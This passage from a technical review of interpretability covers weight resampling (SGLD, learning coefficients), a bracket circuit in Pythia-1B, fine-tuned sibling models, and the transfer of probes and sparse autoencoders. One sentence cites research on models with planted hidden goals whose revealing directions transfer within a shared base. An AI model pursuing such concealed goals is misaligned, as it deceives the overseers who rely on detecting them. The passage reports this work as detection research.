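At nβ = 1,000, nearly every sample keeps the general circuit but loses the quotation. An experiment on such a network avoids interference from many small memorised behaviours. If a finding persists as nβ falls, it probably concerns something that reduces loss a lot relative to the precision it requires in the weights. An earlier checkpoint also has a higher loss, but it lacks whatever takes longest to learn, and networks often memorise before they generalise.

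An explanation of the sampled network does not automatically explain the original, because they are different networks. Sampling is useful for removing distractions, but the result still has to hold in the trained model. Most behaviours will not switch off as cleanly as in the table, because real circuits share weights and many probably fade over overlapping ranges of nβ. Two samples with the same loss may also have lost different behaviours, so a single sample is not enough.

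A failure is also hard to interpret. Some algorithms may only help a network that is already fairly good. Such an algorithm could be the main mechanism in the trained model and still disappear at a higher loss. Loss can be misleading, because some networks can lower it by scaling up their output scores, without computing anything new. Measuring accuracy avoids that problem.

It is also unclear how much extra loss to allow. The usual choice in the theory behind these samplers, β = 1/log n, depends only on the number of examples, n. It corresponds roughly to the gain from memorising a single example, which is much too small for most circuit experiments. The gap in loss between the model and a stronger one would be a more natural scale, though still a rough one.

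No published study appears to have tested whether a language-model circuit survives when the weights are resampled nearby. Researchers have used nearby samples mainly to measure how sensitive the loss is to each component's weights.

### Gradient descent with added noise

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It draws from a localized tempered posterior, meaning a tempered posterior with a prior of strength γ centred on the trained weights θ*. Starting from θ*, the sampler repeats one update:

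$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_B(\theta_t)+\gamma(\theta_t-\theta^*)\Big]+\sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_t.$$

Each update has four steps:

1. Pick a random batch B of examples and compute the gradient of the average loss on it.
2. Move the weights downhill, by an amount that grows with nβ.
3. Pull them back towards θ*, by an amount that grows with γ.
4. Add an independent random number ξ, from a standard normal distribution, to each weight, scaled by the square root of the step size η.

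The noise keeps the weights from settling at the bottom of the basin. After a number of steps, researchers start recording the weights, and each recorded setting is a neighbour. Unlike the Laplace approximation, this method does not assume that the basin is quadratic.

The step size and the pull determine how far the samples spread. *Structural Inference* used a step size of η = 0.001, a pull strength of γ = 300 and nβ = 30. With these settings, the noise moves each weight by about 0.032 per step, and the pull removes 15% of the weight's distance from θ*. Where the loss is flat, each weight ends up varying around θ* with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Whether that is a small change depends on how large the weights are.

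When the pull is weak, the noise accumulates. After s steps, the standard deviation of each weight is about √(ηs) in flat directions, so a weight typically moves ten times as far in a hundred times as many steps. A short run can therefore look stable just because the weights have not had time to move far.

### Counting the directions that matter

Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning, deals with models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Its central quantity describes how quickly the good settings run out as one demands a lower loss. Let K(θ) be the rise in loss above that of the trained network, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings where K is below ε. For small ε,

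$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. The whole number m is often 1, in which case the logarithm drops out. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) equivalently define λ as the number of bits needed to specify a setting that halves the remaining excess loss.

In a network with two weights, let u and v be the weights' changes from their trained values. If K = u² + v², the settings with K below ε form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. In general, a model with d weights that are all determined by the data has λ = d/2.

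If K = (u + v)², changes to the two weights can cancel. The good settings form a strip along the line v = −u, with width proportional to √ε. Dividing the tolerance ε by four halves the strip's area, so λ = 1/2. Although there are two weights, only one direction affects the loss. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of the change contributes 1/4 to λ, and a direction with no effect contributes 0.

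The model with two equal inputs has this loss. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, changing w₁ by u and w₂ by v changes the output by u + v, so the squared error is (u + v)². The learning coefficient is 1/2 everywhere on the line of zero loss, whether the network relies on the first input, the second or both, so two neighbouring models can have the same learning coefficient but different attributions.

Researchers estimate the coefficient from the average loss of the samples:

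$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[L_n(\theta)\big]-L_n(\theta^*)\Big).$$

On average, the samples have a loss about λ/(nβ) higher than the trained network's, so choosing nβ sets the loss for the rerun experiment. If λ is 100 and nβ is 1,000, the average rise is about 0.1. Lowering nβ to 500 doubles it, as long as the samples stay close enough to the trained weights for the volume law to hold.

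The estimate also depends on the pull. For K = (u + v)², it works out as

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{4n\beta}{4n\beta+\gamma}.$$

With γ = 100, the estimate is 0.49 at nβ = 1,000, close to the true 1/2, but only 0.14 at nβ = 10. Making the valley twice as steep, with K = 2(u + v)², raises the estimate at nβ = 10 to 0.22, although the true coefficient is still 1/2. At a low nβ, the estimate mostly measures how steep the loss is, not how many directions matter.

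### Heads that respond to the same text

*Structural Inference* uses the samples to study which kinds of text each attention head deals with. It calculates how the posterior over a head's weights would respond if the training data shifted slightly towards one kind of text. The paper calls this response a susceptibility, by analogy with the way a material's magnetisation responds to a magnetic field.

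To compute it, let φ_C be the rise in average loss when only the weights of component C move and all others stay fixed. Let h be the size of the shift in the data, and ΔL the rate at which the shift changes the loss of a given weight setting. The susceptibility is

$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\varphi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\varphi_C,\Delta L\big].$$

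The angle brackets denote an average over the posterior. The second equality holds because a small shift h multiplies the posterior by exp(−nβhΔL), up to a normalising constant. Differentiating the average then produces the covariance, and the factor nβ cancels. The covariance uses only samples from the original posterior, so there is no need to retrain the network or sample from the shifted posterior.

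For a single token y after a context x, the formula becomes

$$\chi_{xy}^{C}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\varphi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\big],$$

where ℓ_xy is the loss on that token. Suppose that three samples of a head's weights raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If ℓ_xy − L is 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 in the same samples, the covariance is about 0.027 and the susceptibility is −0.027. Damage to the head goes along with worse predictions of this token, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head works against the token. In practice the paper compares each value with the head's average, since part of the covariance is the same for every token.

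The model in the main experiment has 3 million parameters, with two layers of eight attention heads each and no other processing layers. It was trained to predict text in a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, code, legal documents and scientific papers. The researchers sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets and computed every head's susceptibility to each token. This gave a response matrix for each layer, with a row for every token and a column for every head. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in such a matrix.

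The first pattern accounted for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. It was nearly the same for all heads and separated the ends of words from their beginnings. Earlier work had identified five of the 16 heads as an induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences by predicting B after "A B … A". All five had positive loadings on the second pattern, and the other 11 had negative ones.

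The second pattern explains only 1.83% of the variance in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, but it separated the induction circuit in all four networks the researchers trained from different seeds. That consistency is the best evidence for the method, because a pattern this small could easily be noise from the sampler. It also means the finding, as a claim about a group of heads with a shared role, survived retraining. The third pattern partly matched the heads that earlier work had linked to closing brackets, but much less clearly.

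The susceptibilities correlated very little with the change in a token's loss after ablating the head. The paper takes this as a sign that the susceptibilities add new information. The low correlation also makes them harder to validate, since ablation is the usual test of what a head does.

Wang and Murfet tested this more directly by retraining the same kind of 3-million-parameter model, using the second pattern to decide how to reweight tokens in the data. Giving more weight to the tokens associated with induction made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. So the faint pattern identified data that affects how the circuit develops.

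Wang and Murfet also trained transformers to classify bracket sequences. Two algorithms classify the training data perfectly, one by checking that the brackets nest correctly and the other by checking only that there are equally many opening and closing brackets. If two solutions have the same loss, singular learning theory implies that the posterior odds between their basins are roughly the number of training examples raised to the difference in their learning coefficients. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds favour the solution with the lower coefficient by about 100 to 1. When Wang and Murfet reweighted the examples to change this difference, the share of retrained networks that used each algorithm also shifted. They note that applying such odds to ordinary training assumes that training tends to find the solutions the posterior favours, which is still a hypothesis.

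### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

The same kind of geometry is harder to check in a large language model, where there is usually no known circuit to compare it with. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) therefore began by finding a circuit without using geometry. They studied Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP (a block that processes each position separately), for a total of 144 components. Its developers released 154 checkpoints from training.

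The task is to close nested brackets of four types. After "( [", for example, the right closing bracket is "]". A simple algorithm solves it by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and closing the most recent one. Pythia-1B's top prediction is the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of the scored positions. But most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

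Ji and colleagues ablated each component in turn. They also restored components one at a time to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of its original preference for the right bracket over a wrong one. Using attention patterns and further interventions, they assigned roles to 26 components:

| Stage | Components |
|---|---|
| Encode the current token | First-layer MLP and all eight first-layer heads |
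| Update the stack | Five MLPs and three heads in the next layers |
| Read which type of bracket to close | Five heads, from the eighth layer to the fifteenth |
| Turn that type into a closing bracket | One MLP, in the twelfth layer |
| Shape the final prediction | The last three MLPs |

They then fitted a 24-dimensional subspace that encodes which brackets are on the stack, and removed it from the outputs of the components that write to it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the trained model uses the stack information. Keeping only four fitted subspaces in the outputs of 24 components preserved about 76% of the model's preference for the right bracket, so the description is good but incomplete.

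### How far the weights can move

Ji and colleagues then defined a region around each checkpoint in which the model's predictions barely change. A weight setting is inside the region if the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions, which is 0 when the predictions are identical, is at most 0.02 nats, the loss changes by at most 0.1 and accuracy changes by at most two percentage points. The setting must meet these limits both at closing brackets and across all positions, as must the points a quarter of the way and halfway from the checkpoint to it. No weight matrix may move by more than half the root mean square of its weights.

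To sample inside the region, they changed one component at a time in random directions. The radius is the standard deviation of the change, as a fraction of the typical weight. They made 256 draws per radius for each of 33 components (the 26 in the circuit and seven others) at each of the 154 checkpoints. The first column of results gives the share of these 5,082 component–checkpoint pairs for which every draw stayed inside the region.

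| Radius | Pairs with all 256 draws inside | Median share of draws inside | Typical largest KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 99.96% | 100% | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 98.3% | 100% | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 88.5% | 100% | 0.0011 |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 100% | 0.0044 |
| 0.4 | 17.9% | 85.5% | 0.0187 |

The 52% at a radius of 0.2 is the share of pairs in which all 256 draws stayed inside. A single bad draw disqualifies a pair, so the figure does not mean that half of the samples failed, and in the median pair none did. Components can evidently be changed at random by 10% or 20% without much effect on the predictions.

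SGLD moved the weights much farther. Ji and colleagues ran it twice on each of five components and on the whole model, at each of four checkpoints, for a total of 48 runs per choice of settings. The last column shows the loss at closing brackets when the sampler varied the whole final model. This loss was 1.38 before sampling.

| Settings | Median distance moved, in typical weights | Runs ending inside the region | Loss of the whole model |
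|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak pull, nβ = 1.77 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Standard, step size 10⁻⁵ | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard, step size 10⁻⁴ | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Extremely strong pull, γ = 10⁶ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The standard settings, γ = 100 and here nβ = 636, come from a widely used software library for this kind of sampling. With the very weak pull, the model's loss ended up at about 10.8, the loss from guessing uniformly among its 50,304 tokens. The noise in each update was about 100,000 times larger than the gradient term, so the weights essentially followed a random walk.

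With the standard settings and the smaller step, the loss fell instead. The checkpoint had not reached a minimum for this batch of bracket strings, so the sampler fine-tuned the model on those strings. The estimated learning coefficient was negative in at least 21 of the 24 conditions, with a median of −172 at that step size. A real volume exponent cannot be negative, so these estimates don't describe the basin around the checkpoint.

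A stronger pull did not solve the problem. Keeping the weights within 5% of their typical size requires a γ of about 700,000. At that strength the gradient has almost no influence, and the sampler just draws random changes around the trained weights. Ji and colleagues therefore draw those changes directly and discard or reweight them according to their effect on the predictions.

### Is the sampler at fault?

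The results look much worse for SGLD than those from Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark of linear networks with known learning coefficients. But samplers also differed widely in that benchmark. The best was SGLD with RMSProp, which takes smaller steps for weights with large recent gradients and was accurate over a wide range of step sizes. Plain SGLD could be accurate too, but often only at step sizes where a significant fraction of runs diverged.

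Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared plain SGLD with the RMSProp version on the attention heads of a four-layer transformer, where the true coefficients are unknown. Only the RMSProp version gave consistent estimates over training. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed visibly, while plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate numbers. Ji and colleagues used plain SGLD, so part of their criticism may not apply to the RMSProp version.

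Better sampling would not solve the whole problem, though. With γ = 100, the target distribution allows a standard deviation of 0.1 per weight in flat directions. That is roughly four times the typical weight in Pythia-1B, so even a perfect sampler would leave the region. The benchmark also starts from exact minima of linear networks, while a language-model checkpoint is rarely at a minimum for a particular batch of text. Success on the benchmark does not show that standard settings preserve a billion-parameter model's predictions.

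Measurements that leave the region can still be informative. Over training, the estimates from the far-moving runs rose and fell with how well a linear probe could read the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. After controlling for loss, weight size and training step, the median correlation was 0.46, and no measurement inside the region tracked the probe's performance as closely. But for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the median correlation was only 0.02, so the two may share a slow trend without being closely connected.

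*Structural Inference* also used plain SGLD, and it acknowledges that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood. Its four seeds agree, so the results are unlikely to be a pure sampling accident. They would still be easier to interpret if reported with how far the samples moved and how much the model's predictions changed. These figures are essential for the rerun experiment, because it requires a controlled rise in loss, and a network that guesses uniformly can no longer contain a useful circuit.

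### Tightly constrained weights and important components

If a component contributes a lot to a model's predictions, small changes to its weights should raise the loss quickly. Ji and colleagues tested this on all 144 components at the final checkpoint. They estimated the learning coefficients with a Metropolis sampler instead of SGLD. The sampler proposes a random change to a component's weights and always accepts it if it does not increase K, which here is the KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions. If the change raises K by ΔK, the sampler accepts it with probability exp(−τΔK), where τ takes the place of nβ.

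They ranked the components twice, once by this estimate and once by the effect of setting each component's output to zero. The rank correlation (1 would mean identical rankings) was 0.64 on the bracket strings, with 0.51 among the heads alone and 0.80 among the MLPs. On brackets in natural text, the overall correlation fell to 0.16, and the correlation among the heads was slightly negative.

The fall in correlation from 0.64 on synthetic strings to 0.16 on natural text is hard to interpret. The natural text contained only 177 scored positions, against 5,493 in the synthetic strings, and Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit on natural text. Both correlations also depend on how the changes to the weights are scaled, and neither of the two methods used is obviously right. The main analysis scaled each change to the typical weight in its matrix. When every weight was instead given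 the same absolute spread, the correlations were 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text.

At the settings used, the estimate mainly measures how steeply predictions change around the trained weights, as in the two-weight example at a low nβ. It had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the trace of the Fisher matrix, a standard measure of this steepness.

The comparison over training gave a similar result. Changes in a component's Fisher trace had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect. But replacing the component's own ablation effects with the median across all components gave almost the same correlation, 0.50, so most of the agreement comes from a model-wide trend. The correlation was only slightly higher for circuit components (0.56) than for the rest (0.49), so this measure would not have singled out the circuit. Measurement noise is unlikely to explain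 this, because the traces followed nearly the same course when the researchers repeated the measurements on new strings.

A component's Fisher trace can change even when its own weights stay fixed. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models from neighbouring checkpoints to trace the sources of change. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, the layers before it for 35% and the rest of the network for 44%. How tightly the data constrain a head therefore depends partly on the components that supply its input and use its output.

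Even a higher correlation would not show that the circuit survives in nearby networks, because these studies measure how tightly a circuit's weights are constrained without looking for the circuit again in each sampled network. Looking for it would mean repeating the ablations and the stack test in each sample, then comparing the results with the variation from rerunning them on the original model. The model with two equal inputs shows that preserved predictions are not enough to establish that the circuit survives.

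The sampling in Pythia-1B also covers less than the full set of neighbours, because each draw changes only one of the 144 components. This matters most when components can replace one another. Ji and colleagues give the example of f(a, b) = a + b − ab, starting from a = b = 1. Setting either weight to 0 leaves the output at 1, so neither seems to matter when tested separately, but setting both to 0 reduces the output to 0.

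Removing all eight first-layer heads of the bracket circuit together does far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Over training, changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the summed effects of ablating each head alone (0.71), but had almost no correlation with changes in the effect of ablating them all together (0.03). Samples that vary one head at a time can therefore make each head look dispensable, even though the circuit depends on the group.

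## Fine-tuned siblings of one base model

Fine-tuning changes many components at once, in ways that occur in real training. Developers release a base model and then several fine-tuned versions of it, and people use these neighbours every day. An explanation of one version can be reused for the others only if it still holds in them.

Researchers usually study fine-tuning by comparing a base model with one fine-tuned descendant and attributing every difference to the training. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that difference recurs when the same training recipe is run again. They worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, and used three methods to teach it to call software functions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation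 (DPO) trains it to prefer the better of two answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has it generate a group of answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

### A graph of features that fire together

To compare the models, Chen and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions from a large dictionary, and each direction is a candidate feature. SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, so a new dictionary for each model would have added variation of its own. Chen and colleagues instead applied the base model's SAEs to every descendant. They built each model's co-activation graph in four steps:

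1. Run the model on 500 passages from the Pile and record its activations at the last token, in layers 14 and 22.
2. Convert the activations into SAE features. In each layer, 50 of the 32,768 features are active.
3. For each passage, multiply the strength of every active feature in layer 14 by that of every active feature in layer 22, and keep the 2,000 largest of the 2,500 products.
4. Average the products over the passages and keep the 10,000 pairs of features with the highest averages. These are the graph's edges.

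An edge shows that two features tend to be active together. It doesn't show that the first affects the second.

The edge-Jaccard distance between two graphs is 1 minus the Jaccard index of their edges. If x of the 10,000 edges are replaced, the distance is 2x/(10,000 + x), so a distance of 0.06 means about 309 replaced edges.

### Siblings as the yardstick

Five SFT runs moved the graph 0.057 to 0.061 away from the base. But four sibling runs that differed only in their seeds were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. Chen and colleagues call this range the band, and count a run as outside it if the run is farther from the base than any two siblings are from each other.

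| Base model and recipe | Between siblings | From the base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
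| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

The SFT result is clear, and it repeats on a second base model with a different family of SAEs. These runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Updating all the weights gave the same result, with all four runs 0.308 to 0.319 from the base, against a band of 0.095 to 0.126. A dictionary of random directions detected the SFT change about as well as the trained SAE did, so the shift is little evidence about learned features in particular. On function-calling prompts, however, reruns varied so much that the SFT change no longer stood out.

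DPO is at the edge of its band at every length of training. Light GRPO is inside its band, although another light GRPO run raised accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling tasks from 53% to about 89%. The GRPO runs differed in length, and one used a modified reward. These differences probably widened the GRPO band and made a change harder to detect.

The same network can also give different graphs. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the base model's graph on another type of GPU, it moved by 0.037, about as far as one sibling is from another. This shift was measurement noise, which had already misled them in an earlier version of the analysis that mixed GPU types. In that version, the number of DPO runs outside the band rose from 0 to 2 to 4 as training got longer. The trend vanished when they built every graph on one type of GPU, and they withdrew the claim.

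A run inside the band may still contain changes that all its siblings share. Suppose each run replaces c edges that every sibling also replaces, and r edges of its own. It then differs from the base in c + r edges and from a sibling in 2r, so it leaves the band only if c is larger than r. For SFT, the two differences are about 305 and 180 edges, so c is about 215 and r is about 90. For GRPO, they are about 180 and 190, so c is about 85 and r is about 95. On this rough count, all the GRPO runs share nearly half of their changes, despite the zero in the table.

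Some of that overlap may be trivial, because any disturbance will first remove the edges closest to the 10,000-edge cutoff. Chen and colleagues rightly call the GRPO result a non-detection, not evidence that reinforcement learning leaves the features unchanged.

### What four reruns can certify

One SFT run lies 17.8 standard deviations beyond the mean distance between siblings. It is tempting to turn that into a minute p-value, but the six distances behind the standard deviation come from only four runs. Chen and colleagues prove that k reruns can't certify anything better than

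$$p\le\frac{1}{k+1},$$

however large the effect.

The proof starts from the hypothesis that fine-tuning does no more than rerunning does, so the base behaves like one more run. With k = 4, that gives five interchangeable networks. A network is the odd one out if it is farther from each of the others than any of those are from one another. At most one network can be the odd one out, because if A and B both were, each would have to be farther than the other from any third network. All five are equally likely to be the odd one out, so the probability that it is the base is at most 1/5.

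Reaching p = 0.05 requires 19 reruns that all fall outside the band. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT siblings, and all 20 fell outside, which gives p ≤ 1/21, or about 0.048. The extra runs also widened the band from 0.034–0.038 to 0.030–0.039, which gives reason to doubt the DPO runs that landed just outside a band built from four runs.

The hypothesis is artificial because the base is the starting point of every run rather than another run. If the runs shared no changes (c = 0), the base would be closer to each run than the runs would be to one another. The test may therefore be stricter than 1/5 suggests, although Chen and colleagues don't claim this for real graphs.

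Comparing two recipes needs fewer runs. After 29 steps, all four SFT runs were farther from the base than all four DPO runs. Two of the 70 ways to split eight runs into two groups of four separate the groups completely, so the p-value is 1/35. The recipes also used different data and learning rates that differed by a factor of ten, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

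### Why a moved graph is not a changed mechanism

Two networks can have different graphs and still compute an answer in the same way. Chen and colleagues therefore registered a causal test in advance. They listed the layer-14 features whose edges appeared only in the SFT graph (S) and those whose edges appeared only in the base graph (B). In each model they replaced one set's activations with values from another prompt and measured how far the predictions moved, in KL divergence, over 4,816 new passages. Writing Δ(model, set) for that movement, the decisive quantity was

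$$I=\big[\Delta(\text{SFT},S)-\Delta(\text{SFT},B)\big]-\big[\Delta(\text{base},S)-\Delta(\text{base},B)\big].$$

If SFT had built a new mechanism from the features in S, those features should matter more in the SFT model than in the base model, and the value of I should be positive.

The features in S certainly matter. With 10,000 edges, disturbing them moved the SFT model's predictions 12 times as much as disturbing random features that fire equally often (3.5 times by the median). But the value of I was −0.016 with 10,000 edges and −0.027 with 5,000, so relative to B they mattered slightly less after SFT than before. With 2,000 edges, the base-specific features had less effect in the base model than random ones, which made the comparison meaningless.

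A smaller check gave a similar result. SFT had mostly weakened edges into a single layer-22 feature, which responds to numbers, whitespace and markup. Removing the features that fed those edges raised its activity by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the SFT model, so their causal influence had not weakened with the edges. Chen and colleagues therefore claim a reproducible change in which features fire together, but no change of mechanism.

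They don't report loss barriers, so it remains an assumption that their siblings share a basin. Kwok and colleagues found barriers between fine-tuned copies of BERT, which shows that the assumption can fail.

### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

Circuit studies examine a model's mechanisms directly, and the early ones found that fine-tuning mostly preserves them. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) identified a circuit of 72 attention heads that Llama-7B, an early model from Meta, uses to track which object is in each of seven boxes. Some heads locate the right object in the text, others pass its position to the end of the text, and a last group uses that position to retrieve the object.

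They then kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model and ablated all the others.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, circuit alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

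In the arithmetic models, the circuit alone did better than the whole base model, so fine-tuning had improved these heads. Each group of heads also kept its role. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the object-fetching heads from the arithmetic models into the base model, its accuracy rose to the fine-tuned level. That could only work if the models represent this information in nearly the same coordinates.

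The claims about components, roles and the effect of an intervention survived, but the claim that these 72 heads are the complete circuit did not. A fresh search in each arithmetic model found 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72. Some of the additional heads may come from the search rather than from fine-tuning, since circuits vary a lot even when researchers only resample the prompts. There was also only one run per recipe, and the baseline is easy to beat because it uses random sets of heads, which have almost no accuracy.

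A head can also stay in a circuit while its role changes. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, in which the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. They measured how much higher the model scored the right name than the wrong one. Three passes through correct examples raised this margin from 3.55 to 11.56, and the original circuit still accounted for about 9.3 of the new margin. A head that had served as a backup became one of the main heads that copy the name.

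Chhabra and colleagues also trained the model on sentences with the wrong ending, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes the margin was −11.06. The heads that had promoted the right name now promoted the wrong one, and those that had suppressed the right name now suppressed the wrong one. A head described as copying the recipient's name therefore fits that description only in the original model, though it helps choose the name in both. When the researchers retrained the corrupted model on correct sentences, the old roles returned in a circuit much like the original.

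Post-training can reorganise a model much more than this if it changes how the model generates text. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied two 7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had converted from models that write left to right into models that fill in blanks in any order. For each task, they compared the 1,000 connections with the highest attribution scores before the conversion with the top 1,000 after it. When the task was to choose a year later than a given one, the Jaccard overlap was 0.290 for the Qwen model and 0.054 for the Llama model. On an arithmetic puzzle whose steps must reach a set target, the overlap was 0.008 for Qwen, meaning that the two sets shared only 16 of their 1,000 connections, and 0.032 for Llama. Most of the attribution on the puzzle also moved from around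 layer 17 to around layer 5.

There was no second conversion run, so we can't tell how much siblings would differ. A low overlap is also hard to interpret on its own, since Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of only 0.56 between circuits from the same model. The shift towards earlier layers is better evidence, because it held across resampled prompts and in both model families.

None of these three circuit studies reports a loss barrier. Copying activations into Llama-7B worked, which suggests that the models share coordinates, but it doesn't show that the loss stays low on the line between their weights.

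### Reusing probes, steering vectors and dictionaries

A linear probe is a classifier that detects one property from a weighted sum of a model's activations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests and applied them unchanged to two descendants of each. One descendant was an instruction-tuned chat model, and the other was a distilled model, fine-tuned on reasoning generated by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

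Tsatsos also measured how far fine-tuning had rotated the safety direction, which runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones. The AUCs below measure how well the scores separate unsafe prompts from safe ones.

| Base model | AUC on the base | Distilled: change in AUC, rotation | Instruction-tuned: change in AUC, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003, 34.9° | −0.006, 33.6° |
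| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011, 35.1° | +0.017, 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003, 31.2° | +0.027, 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010, 30.5° | +0.006, 17.1° |

The probes worked almost as well after rotations of up to 35°. Geometry explains part of this. If the safety direction tilts by 30°, its component along the probe's direction shrinks to cos 30°, or 87%. Suppose the safe and unsafe scores form two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. The AUC is then 0.921, and shrinking the gap to 87% only lowers it to 0.890. In the distilled models, the real probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, compared with the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. Some of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probe's scores.

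AUC only measures ranking, and the probes' default thresholds transferred less well. On a second set of prompts, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sound harmful, and 38% to 68% in the distilled models. The base-model probes' AUC on those prompts was as little as 0.03 higher than a text-only classifier's, so part of what transfers may be sensitivity to alarming words. Tsatsos tested one checkpoint per descendant and did not report loss barriers, so the results establish neither variation among siblings nor a shared basin.

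A probe's failure to transfer is informative only if the probe worked on the original model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) therefore keeps only probes with a training AUC of at least 0.95 and checks that they generalise within the unmodified model before scoring them on fine-tuned versions. Transfer seems to depend on the models sharing a base. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on models with planted hidden goals, in which directions that revealed the hidden behaviour generalised between models with the same base but not between models with different bases.

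Steering is a harder test than reading, because the direction has to change what the model does. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors that improve mathematical performance when added to a model's activations, then swapped them between related models. In base models, vectors from instruction-tuned and mathematics models produced 28% to 74% of the improvement that the base models' own vectors did. The paper concludes that fine-tuning largely preserves these directions, which seems too strong for the lower figures.

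Researchers also routinely apply a base model's SAE to models fine-tuned from it, as *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) did with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The evidence that this works is mostly good but uneven. According to Tsatsos's review, Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that the base SAE for Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model, but that the base SAE for Gemma 2B reconstructed its chat model poorly. Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that reconstruction was 7% to 8% worse across three model families and that the same features fired in different patterns.

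An SAE can reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations well and still fail to capture what fine-tuning changed. Chen and colleagues' base SAE for Qwen3-1.7B explained about 94% of the variance in the base, SFT and GRPO models. They compared the actual change in activations with the change as the SAE represents it. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.32 for SFT and 0.26 for GRPO, where 1 would be a perfect match in direction.

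## Networks joined by low-loss paths that rely on different cues

None of the fine-tuning studies above reports a loss barrier, so they can't show whether barriers predict which findings carry over to another model. Such a prediction would be useful because measuring a barrier only requires computing the loss of a few weighted averages of the two networks, which is much less work than repeating a circuit study on the second network.

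In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) found curved low-loss paths, but no straight ones, between networks that use different parts of an image, such as an object's shape and its background. They conjectured that a loss barrier on the straight line between two networks means that the networks work differently. Later work on transformers has made this conjecture much harder to apply.

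### How to find a curved path

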